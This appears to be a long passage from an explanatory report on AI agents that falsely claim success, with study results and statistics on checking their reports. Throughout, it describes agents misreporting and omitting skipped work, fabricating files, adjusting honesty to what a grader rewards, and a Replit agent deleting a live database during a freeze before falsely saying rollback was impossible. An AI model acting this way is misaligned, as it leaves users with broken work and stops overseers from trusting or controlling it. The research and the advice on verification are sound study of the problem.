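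Agents overstated success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent had left out a required part of the task. In 71, its work failed under a condition it had promised to handle. For example, one agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it.

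### How many reports contain one

Those cases all began with a complaint, so we can't tell from them how common unfaithful claims are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that described work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

This figure differs from the share of tasks that failed. In one of the complaint cases, an agent correctly created four to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had actually gone to 10. The report was unfaithful even though the files were all there. Conversely, an agent that fails and admits it can write a faithful report, and one that leaves out a failure may make no claim that an annotator could mark as wrong. Estimating how often a *success report* is false requires comparing it with the outcome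 of the task, as several benchmarks do.

The figure also doesn't confirm the 35.3% that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich set aside, because it is a share of reports and theirs was a share of claims. Yang and colleagues don't state what share of claims was unfaithful, but the accuracy figures they publish for a detector imply that about a fifth were, out of 2,356 claims in 409 of the sampled reports.

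The reports averaged nearly six claims each. If each claim had an independent one-in-five chance of being unfaithful, about 70% of reports would have contained at least one unfaithful claim, but only 37% did. The errors must therefore cluster in some reports, perhaps partly because long reports contain more claims. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim. A user who finds one in a report has good reason to doubt the other claims.

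### What the corrections cost

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 of the complaint cases from the first disputed report until the user and the agent finished dealing with the problem. This took a mean of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, because some cases took much longer, with one in ten taking more than 32 minutes. In the "Done" case, the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first pushed to another wrong place, then found the fork, pushed there and confirmed that the pull request had changed.

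The 12.7 minutes exclude the time between an agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user may have been reading, testing or doing something else. They include the time spent sorting out the problem, only some of which was due to the false claim. If the first agent had written that it couldn't find the fork, someone would still have had to push the changes there.

Yang and colleagues also labelled 40% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. The share was still 31% when they left out the messages that first challenged the report. Some of this dissatisfaction was surely about software that didn't work, and the comparison sessions weren't matched for this.

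The more serious limit is that every case involved a user who noticed the error and an agent that admitted it. If a user accepted a false report and never found out, the data include neither the case nor any harm it caused. This may also distort the proportions of the four categories, because people notice that a program doesn't start more easily than they notice a wrong explanation. Overstated success may therefore be less dominant among all unfaithful claims than among these. Yang and colleagues also left out 56 claims because they couldn't settle them from the records.

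The random sample avoids the first problem but shares others. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers chose to record their sessions, and it may be missing sessions whose results a developer threw away. Yang and colleagues present 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for the whole collection, let alone for office work or private company code.

### Cases outside the coding sessions

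Other kinds of agent make similar errors. In one test, a browser agent running on the language model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. It entered the username and password and clicked the login button. A "Logout" link appeared, and the agent correctly noted that this meant it had logged in. It then clicked the link and logged itself out. The page now showed a "Login" link, which meant the agent was no longer logged in, but the agent reported the link as a sign of a successful login. No command had failed, so nothing in the run looked like an error.

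In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) recounts a case that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to her. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and repair. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, though Smyth and colleagues also found skipped files in their tests.

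In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. He recovered it manually. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly also fabricated test results and data.

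The claim about the rollback was false, and if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up data he could still recover. Users therefore have reason to check an agent's reports of failure as well as its reports of success, particularly before doing something irreversible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its reports more accurate.

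### Why agents make false claims

One explanation for false completion reports involves reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from work that looks finished, a model can earn a high score with either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives this as one way models learn to deceive, and mentions that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, sometimes said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

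OpenAI trained o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, on tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. In tests with similar obstacles, false or misleading responses fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with gpt-5-thinking on coding tasks, and from 61% to 11% on browsing tasks with broken tools. In a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use, an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

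These results show that training can reduce false claims, but they are weaker evidence that fallible graders caused those claims. The two models differed in many other ways, and rewarding honesty might reduce false reports whatever their cause. The test tasks also resembled the training tasks, which may be why the improvement was greater on them than in ordinary conversations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether o3's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers took versions of the model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained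 the other on documents stating the reverse. If that belief affects honesty, the two copies should behave differently.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The two copies differed much more in honesty when they came from late in training than from early in training. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. So during this training run, the model's honesty came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader. But neither test involved an ordinary completion report, and the models were unfinished versions that OpenAI had not released.

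In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes behaviour he calls "apparent-success-seeking." He blames it mainly on the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He bases this on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An agent setting up new computers ran a script that printed errors, then told him the job was done. In another case, he asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the agent described the result as an "additive approach."

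Greenblatt's examples are one person's experience of giving agents unusually large and difficult tasks, often without supervision. He says that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming will probably see much less of this. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his.

Training can produce inaccurate reports even when graders aren't fooled. If a grader runs the code but never compares the final message with the log, the report's accuracy doesn't affect the score. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers' suggestion that current rewards favour correct code and completed tasks because the accuracy of a report is harder to measure. This seems likely but has had little direct testing. Greenblatt suspects that weak checking also discourages agents from testing their own work. In his experience, they prefer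 narrow tests that are sure to pass, perhaps because failed tests coincided with low scores in training.

Some evidence suggests that reassuring language can raise a model's scores. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, which includes a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and a judge scored them higher although they were no more accurate. But confident wording doesn't work on every judge. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, fixed persuasive answers that ignored the task won fewer than 1% of comparisons.

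Nolan's article adds cost-cutting as a possible cause. Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist who works on agents, told her that human graders had tended to prefer long answers. He said developers then trained models to be brief to save money, and models pushed too far toward brevity quietly did less than users asked. He offered no measurements, and his explanation fits skipped work better than it fits false claims that the work was done.

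Some false reports may not need to be explained by training, because the agent simply misread a tool's output. The "All clean" report is an obvious candidate. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes another, in which Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent told him where the files were, but they weren't there. The agent later said that the command to create the folder had probably failed without an error message, and that it had then misread the move commands as successful.

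When an agent misreads output, the evidence is often in the log, where anyone can compare the output with the agent's claim. Yang and colleagues classified 21 of their 339 claims (6.2%) as misreported check results, although they did not try to establish causes. Misreading may also explain some of the larger categories, such as claims in which an agent takes a passing test to prove more than it does.

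The wrong reports in *AutoformBench*, and those of the stronger agent in *CURA*, were all false claims of success. This doesn't rule out misreading, even though one might expect simple mistakes to produce about as many false reports of failure. When a command fails without an error message, its output looks like success, so an agent that misjudges it will nearly always mistake failure for success.

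### False reports and intent to deceive

A report is false if it doesn't match what happened. To deceive in the everyday sense, an agent must also have some representation that the task wasn't done and report success anyway to mislead the user. A reader can establish the mismatch from the log, but usually can't establish the agent's representation or intent from the log alone. OpenAI uses a broader definition, counting a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so its percentages don't measure intent.

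A model's written reasoning can help expose a false report, because it may contain an admission that the final message leaves out. OpenAI's monitor looked for such discrepancies, and about 81% of its flags were correct on a test set. That share would be lower in ordinary traffic if deception is rarer there than in the test set. A report can also be false when the agent isn't hiding anything. The browser agent that logged itself out had reasoned correctly before its last click, when it was still logged in, and its report gave no sign that it had noticed the change afterwards.

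When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The information was evidently available to it, but it's unclear whether the agent had used it when writing the report or worked out the answer only when he asked. In his essay for Redwood Research, he writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and he attributes most of the behaviour to habits learned in training and to something like motivated reasoning. One of his examples is harder to excuse. He let an agent stop only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist, and it sometimes made that statement when it was plainly untrue.

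An agent's confession is also poor evidence of its motive. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, but it produced that explanation in the same way as its false claim about the rollback. Højmark and colleagues provide more informative evidence because they changed what the model believed and observed what it did. Their experiment supports the idea that some models adjust their honesty to what they expect a grader to reward, but can't show that this happened in any particular false report.

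Asking an agent "Did you really finish?" may reveal that it skipped part of the job without mentioning it. The question is much less likely to reveal that the agent misread the evidence, because it will probably read it the same way again.

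## Estimating how often a report of success is false

Many published figures on false success reports measure the share of an agent's failures that it reported as successes. A user who receives a success report needs to know the share of success reports that are false, which can be several times smaller.

### Converting one share into the other

Suppose an agent takes on 1,000 tasks, fails 200 and reports 92 of those failures (46%) as successes. If it also reports all 800 completed tasks as done, the user receives 892 success reports, of which 92 (10.3%) are false.

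In general, let *q* be the share of tasks the agent fails, *m* the share of those failures it reports as successes, and *s* the share of completed tasks it reports as successes. Then

false share of success reports = *qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

This is Bayes' theorem again, and the result equals 1 − NPV. The example assumes that *s* is 1. Kumar and colleagues ran an agent that claimed success on 267 of the 290 tasks it solved, so its *s* was 92%. Using 92% in the example raises the false share only slightly, to 11.1%. The failure rate affects the false share far more, as it did in the 100-task example.

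Some figures have other denominators. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37.24% of reports. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment between agent and developer. To convert either figure into the chance that a success report is false, a reader would also need to know how many success reports the agents sent and how many tasks they failed.

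### Customer service and personal apps

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* includes enough counts to estimate how often a report of success is false. It analyses 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families help simulated customers with flight changes, refunds or faulty phones. A program checks each run by comparing the final state of the system with the state the task required. The study labelled the closing message of each of the 1,730 failed runs by searching for phrases that assert success, such as "all set", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". A manual check of 200 of these labels confirmed 91.5% of those checked.

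| Domain | Runs | Failed | Failures reported as success | Success reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 (22%) | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 (22%) | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 (11%) | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 (18%) | 36% | about 7% |

The conversion in the last column assumes that every completed task ended with a success report. The study also gives the retail share as 48%, which makes almost no difference. The 7% is 616 false successes out of 8,762 success reports. It may be too low, because another 361 failures ended with a message that matched both kinds of phrase or neither. If customers had taken all of those messages as success reports, 10.7% of success reports would have been false.

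Telecom may stand out because its simulated customers can check for themselves whether the problem is fixed. An agent is unlikely to close with "all set" after the customer has replied that the phone still doesn't work. The study offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain where customers can check and it produced just 15 false successes. The search phrases probably don't explain the difference, because the share of unclear messages was about the same in telecom (18%) as in airline (17%).

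The rate of false success reports varied almost as much between models as between domains. GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview reported 79%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it acts, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The study found a higher share in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents write code to do the tasks and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry, the agent recorded "success".

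Part of the gap between 75.8% and the 45–48% in airline and retail comes from the way the study counted. AppWorld agents had only two words to choose from, so no report could be unclear, and the study left out runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Dropping the unclear messages from tau2-bench as well raises the shares to about 54% in airline and 63% in retail. The study also left out two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, and including them would have raised the AppWorld figure. The rest of the gap could be due to the models, since the AppWorld runs used older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

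AppWorld agents reported success on 88.2% of the easy tasks they failed and 70.1% of the hardest tasks they failed. Success reports are probably still more reliable on easy tasks, because agents fail fewer of them. For example, if agents failed 5% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hardest, 4.4% of success reports would be false on the easy tasks and 41% on the hardest.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

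Researchers can also make every task impossible and see what the agent reports. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 tasks and 11 models, most of them from 2025. They broke the tools for reading files, attached files that lacked the answer, or asked for documents that did not exist. The tasks were otherwise ordinary, and the instructions did not encourage the agent to hide a problem. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

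| Obstacle | What counted as a misleading answer | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for reading the file is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacks the information | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File is unreadable, but one with a similar name is readable | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
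| No tool for downloading a document | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| Document does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last two settings, agents sometimes wrote the missing document themselves and saved it as though they had downloaded it, so a user who looked in the folder would have found a file. They did this in 22.3% of cases when they had no download tool and in 45.0% of cases when the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues leniently counted an agent as honest if it disclosed the invention anywhere, even through a hint inside the made-up file.

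Every success report in this experiment was false because no task could succeed. The percentages are therefore values of *m* for particular obstacles, not the chance that a success report is false. A model's *m* also varies with the obstacle. GPT-5 always reported that a document did not exist, but it failed to report a missing download tool 72.5% of the time.

The wording of the task also affected how often agents concealed failures. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus concealed 87.5% of failures when the instructions required a strict output format, such as a choice among fixed answers, and 47.5% when they didn't. Without the format, the rate also fell from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A strict format may leave the agent no obvious place to report a failure.

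Explicit instructions to be honest lowered concealment by 33 to 48 percentage points in the same three models, but it still ranged from 25% to 50%. Guo and colleagues also gave an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Concealment fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

### Long reviews that agents could have finished

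Most tasks that users give agents are possible, but an agent may stop before finishing. OverclaimBench, the test by Smyth and colleagues that separates false claims from omissions, measures what agents report on such tasks. In its five scenarios, agents audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of an infrastructure system (100), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240), or turn a software team's backlog into a plan (519). Each of the main commercial models can process all the files in a scenario at once.

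Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. Agents explicitly claimed complete coverage in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

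Some of the false claims were extreme, such as Claude Sonnet 5's report that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. Omissions could be more subtle. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not say that it had opened only 136 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 once reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had skipped.

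The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each scenario, so they could also see what the gaps cost.

| Run | Number of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

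Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, but they had warned their users. Their higher miss rate probably doesn't reflect worse work, because many of the admissions came from the proof scenario, where the defects were hardest to find. Agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects, partly because an agent can touch a file without reading much of it. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% when they had not.

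A user knows only whether her report admits a gap, not which row of the table it belongs to. Excluding the 152 runs with an admission leaves 988, of which at most 366 (37%) had touched every file. So at least 63% of reports without an admission came from an incomplete review. The 37% is an upper limit because the judge never read the reports from runs that touched every file. Some of those may also have admitted a gap, and removing them would lower the share. If "complete" meant that every line had appeared in the agent's tool results, the limit would drop to about 22%, because only 19.3% of all runs met that standard.

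The unread reports also make it impossible to calculate the PPV, which here is the share of admissions that are true. All 152 admissions in the table are true, but only because the judge looked solely at incomplete runs. If all 366 agents that touched every file had said they skipped some, the PPV would be 29%. If none had, it would be 100%. Reading those reports would not be enough to settle the matter, because an agent that saw one line of each file and admitted to skimming would be telling the truth, although the benchmark counts it as having touched everything. If "done" is treated as the signal instead, the PPV is the share of claims of full coverage that are true. The data show only that this is at most 366 in 775, or 47%.

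#### When agents must delegate

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more accurately when they split up the reading. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the five scenarios under instructions that either required or prohibited subagents (other agents that the main agent starts and directs). Each instruction was tested in 600 runs.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
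| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage without making agents more honest. That is a fair reading of the second row, since requiring subagents made an unfinished review less likely to come with a warning. The increase in that row came from the Claude models, while the GPT models were close to 100% either way. But the third row shows that the person who receives the review is better off, because a review without a warning is more likely to be finished. Using the same calculation as before, the share of reports without an admission that could have followed a complete review rises from at most 48% to at most 69%.

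The reviews that stayed incomplete when agents had subagents may also have had smaller gaps. On average, agents with subagents touched 97.3% of the files, compared with 86.9% for those without. A main agent may not notice that a subagent missed a handful of files, whereas an agent that has read only a tenth of the collection should know its review is incomplete.

#### What the results say about newer models

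OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models after it had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure on impossible tasks. On OverclaimBench, the GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Counting omissions as well, 93.6% of these incomplete runs were misleading. This suggests that training a model to admit that a tool is broken may not teach it to admit that it stopped reading. It doesn't show that the remedy failed, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare.

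The OverclaimBench rates may all be overestimates. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. The omissions are also debatable, since a good reviewer may search a collection for likely problems without opening every file. But a good reviewer would also explain this when asked about the scope of the review, and these agents were asked.

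The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of its disagreements were about whether a misleading report was a false claim or an omission. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge was given a list of the untouched files, so it only had to interpret the report.

### Figures from developers

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what safeguards it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test much like those of Guo and colleagues. The model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final message does not acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for its successor, Astra. Under simulated time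 budgets from four minutes to a year, Astra's rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3%.

This is a large improvement, but it concerns a single obstacle. If search were unavailable on one task in 100 and nothing else went wrong, about 0.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's success reports would be false, compared with about 0.02% of Astra's. The size of the improvement may also depend on details of the test. OpenAI described the gap between the two models as tenfold at launch, based on an earlier version of the evaluation, but it is almost fiftyfold in the later figures.

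Another of OpenAI's tests counts false statements made during coding tasks about completed actions, checks and work still running in the background. In the launch version, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose tasks that would draw out dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products include to prevent it, and it warns that the rates will not match those in ordinary use. In Smyth and colleagues' test of long reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol was misleading in 56 of its 59 incomplete runs. They did not test Astra, so it's unclear whether its lower rate extends to long reviews.

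OpenAI tested something closer to ordinary work by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had the new model produce that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor flagged low-severity problems in 13.62% of the tasks with Astra and 19.46% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These problems include exaggerated claims of success and overstated confidence, but also other misbehaviour, so the rate of false success reports could be anywhere below these totals. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, and it may have behaved better as a result.

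Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This weakness is related, but it concerns the model's beliefs about its answers, not how often it wrongly reports that a task is finished. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When it does, a user might receive a false report even if the agent made no mistake in its own part of the work.

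### Why a user can't borrow these rates

The user with the invoices can't treat any of these numbers as the chance that her folder is incomplete. The tau2-bench rates are closest in form to what she needs, because they cover a mix of successes and failures that nobody selected to produce false reports. But the tasks were refunds and flight changes for simulated customers. Her agent might fail much less often at copying files, or much more often if her accountant's folder has unusual permissions.

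The software and instructions an agent works with also affect how often it falsely reports success. In *AutoformBench*, a proof checker probably kept false reports rare. The instructions given to Kumar and colleagues' agent discouraged it from reporting failure. If the user's agent counts the files in the destination folder before it reports, its rate of false reports could be low even if the same model did badly in a published test.

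She must also decide what counts as done. A benchmark marks a refund of the wrong amount as a failure, and she would probably agree. She may not care that an agent renamed an invoice, unless her accountant searches by file name. So two users who give the same agent the same jobs could have different rates of false success reports.

A benchmark's *m* may not apply to her tasks, since *m* varied from 3% to 79% within tau2-bench alone, depending on the domain and the model. To combine it with her own failure rate, she would also have to check a sample of tasks properly, and she could then count the false success reports directly instead of using the formula.

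### Measuring the rate with random checks

Suppose the agent sent her 180 success reports last quarter. She numbers them and has a spreadsheet pick 30 at random. For each of the 30, she compares the folder with the list of invoices in her accounting software and opens the files to make sure they are the right ones. Before she starts checking, she should decide what makes a report false, so that she doesn't excuse small faults as she finds them.

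The reports she checks have to be a random sample. If she checked only the reports that looked suspicious, she would probably overestimate the rate, and if she checked only the jobs that were quick to verify, she might underestimate it. Errors discovered by accident are an even worse guide, since many errors are never discovered.

If she finds no false reports, the rate may still be well above zero. With a true rate *p*, the chance that 30 random checks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰. At a rate of 5%, that happens 21% of the time, so she could easily have been lucky. At 10%, it happens only 4% of the time. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance would be exactly 5%:

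*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

She can replace 30 with the number of checks she has made. Dividing 3 by that number gives a quick approximation, which is 10% here.

| Checks, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate of false success reports |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The bound means that 30 clean checks can't rule out a false-report rate as high as 9.5%, although the true rate could be 1%, or zero. Someone who needs to know that fewer than one report in 100 is false would need about 300 clean checks.

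If she does find false reports, she can use their share of the sample to estimate the overall rate, but 30 checks give only a rough estimate. Three false reports would suggest a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. That may still be enough to act on, since it would make a rate as low as one in 1,000 very hard to believe.

This assumes that the checks find every false report. If she only checked that the folder contained 212 files, she wouldn't notice that the agent had copied one invoice twice and left out another. If her checks catch 80% of false reports, the bound after 30 clean results rises from 9.5% to 11.9%, and if they catch only half, it rises to 19%. She seldom knows what share her checks catch, so 30 careful checks are better than 60 quick ones that might miss the faults she is worried about.

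It can help to sample different kinds of work separately. Suppose 150 of the 180 reports concern small batches and 30 concern large ones, and she checks 15 of each. She finds no false reports among the small batches and three among the large. Weighting each group's rate by its size gives an overall rate of (150 × 0% + 30 × 20%) / 180, or 3.3%. Pooling the results would give 3 in 30, or 10%, which is too high because she checked half of the large-batch reports but only a tenth of the small-batch ones. The separate rates are more useful to her than the average because they suggest that the false reports are concentrated in the large batches.

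She should spread the sample over the whole quarter. If an expired password spoiled every job one Tuesday, she would learn little about the agent from 30 of that day's reports. The estimate applies only to the agent she sampled, so she needs a fresh sample when the developer replaces the model, or when she gives the agent new tools or a new kind of job. The rate in OpenAI's search test fell from 77.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.6% with Astra, and a change of model could also raise it.

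## Deciding when to check and which check to use

The user can roughly estimate how many success reports are false by checking a random sample. But to decide whether to open the folder today, she needs to know more than that 10% of reports are false. She also has to consider how much trouble a false report would cause, how long the check takes and how likely it is to reveal a problem.

### When a check pays for itself

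A check is worth making when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the success report is false (in the conversion formula, *q* was the share of tasks the agent fails). The other terms are *d*, the chance that the check would reveal a false report; *L*, the loss she avoids by finding out now instead of later; and *C*, the time or money she spends checking. She can measure *L* and *C* in minutes or money, as long as she uses the same unit for both.

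In the 100-task example, 13.3% of success reports were false. Suppose she takes 15 minutes to compare the folder with the list of invoices in her accounting software, and this check catches nine in ten false reports. If finding out later would add 240 minutes to her work, the check saves 0.133 × 0.9 × 240 = 28.8 minutes on average, which is more than the 15 minutes it takes. If finding out later would add only 60 minutes, the check saves 7.2 minutes on average and she should skip it. The check breaks even when finding out later would add 125 minutes.

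*L* includes only the extra trouble caused by finding the failure late. If 14 invoices are missing, someone has to copy them whether she finds out today or next month, so *L* doesn't include that work. It would include the accountant having to correct a tax return. If the accountant always counts the invoices on arrival and would phone her the same day, *L* is close to zero. If she is about to delete her own copies, *L* could be enormous. The best time to check is therefore often just before a step that she can't undo.

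She will rarely know *q* or *L* precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. The table gives the smallest loss at which a check is worth doing, assuming the check would catch 90% of false reports.

| Chance that the report is false | 2-minute check | 15-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 222 minutes | 1,667 minutes |
| 5% | 44 minutes | 333 minutes |
| 13.3% | 17 minutes | 125 minutes |
| 40% | 6 minutes | 42 minutes |

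When she can choose between checks, the best is the one with the largest *qdL* − *C*. Counting the files might take one minute and reveal half of all false reports. With *L* at 240 minutes, the count saves 16 minutes for a net gain of 15, compared with 13.8 for the full comparison. If the count comes out right, the chance that the report is false drops to 7.1%. The full comparison would then catch 80% of the remaining faults (assuming it catches everything the count does). That would save another 13.7 minutes but take 15, so she can stop after counting. If *L* were twice as large, she should go on to the full comparison.

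The rule counts only a check's benefit to the task at hand. She also learns something about *q* from each check, so she should still randomly check some jobs where that benefit alone wouldn't justify it. The rule also uses averages, so someone who could not survive the loss may sensibly check even when the average saving is less than the cost of the check.

Yang and colleagues recommend that developers check reports routinely, not only when something looks suspicious, and let the depth of the check depend on the decision. The best support for this is their random sample, in which 37% of reports contained an unfaithful claim. The advice is compatible with the rule if "routinely" means always asking what depends on the report. The user can then leave a miscounted total alone if nothing depends on it.

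### How workload affects checking

People adjust their checking to how often an alarm's silence is wrong, but they also check less when they are busy. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which 256 participants operated a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies by doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system judged containers of finished product, showing a green light for acceptable ones and a red light for faulty ones. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so the share of green lights that were correct (the NPV) ranged from 98% down to 41% across five groups. Participants practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them the true figures.

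In the first experiment, participants could only accept a light or override it. They accepted more than 90% of green lights in every group except the one with an NPV of 41%. In the second, participants could also open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. They checked almost no green lights when the NPV was 98%, but about 40% when it was 93%. The same difference in NPV had no visible effect on people who couldn't check.

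The third experiment made each check take about 14 seconds, and participants checked only a little less. The fourth added another task, and participants checked about 9% of green lights when the NPV was 93%. Participants seem to have responded more to how busy they were than to how long each check took, but each experiment used different people, in groups of only 12 to 16.

Checking less was probably the better choice here. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so catching a fault behind a green light was worth four points. Eight seconds of ordering was worth a little over one point, judging by the number of orders people completed in the first experiment. With an NPV of 93%, 7% of green lights were wrong, so a check gained an average of 0.07 × 4 = 0.28 points, far less than the lost ordering time was worth. By this rough calculation, checks were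 worthwhile only when about 29% or more of green lights were wrong. Manzey and colleagues also thought that the extra workload had made some decisions more rational.

Participants in the second experiment also checked most red lights when only 10% of them were true. Ignoring one of these lights without checking carried a 10% risk of being wrong. Obeying a red light carried the same risk in the group where 90% were true, yet people in that group often obeyed without checking. Participants seem to have minded missing a fault more than reworking a good container, even though both mistakes carried the same penalty. The researchers saw no sign that false alarms made people distrust green lights. However, green lights were also more often correct in the groups with more false alarms, and the experiments weren't designed to detect such an effect.

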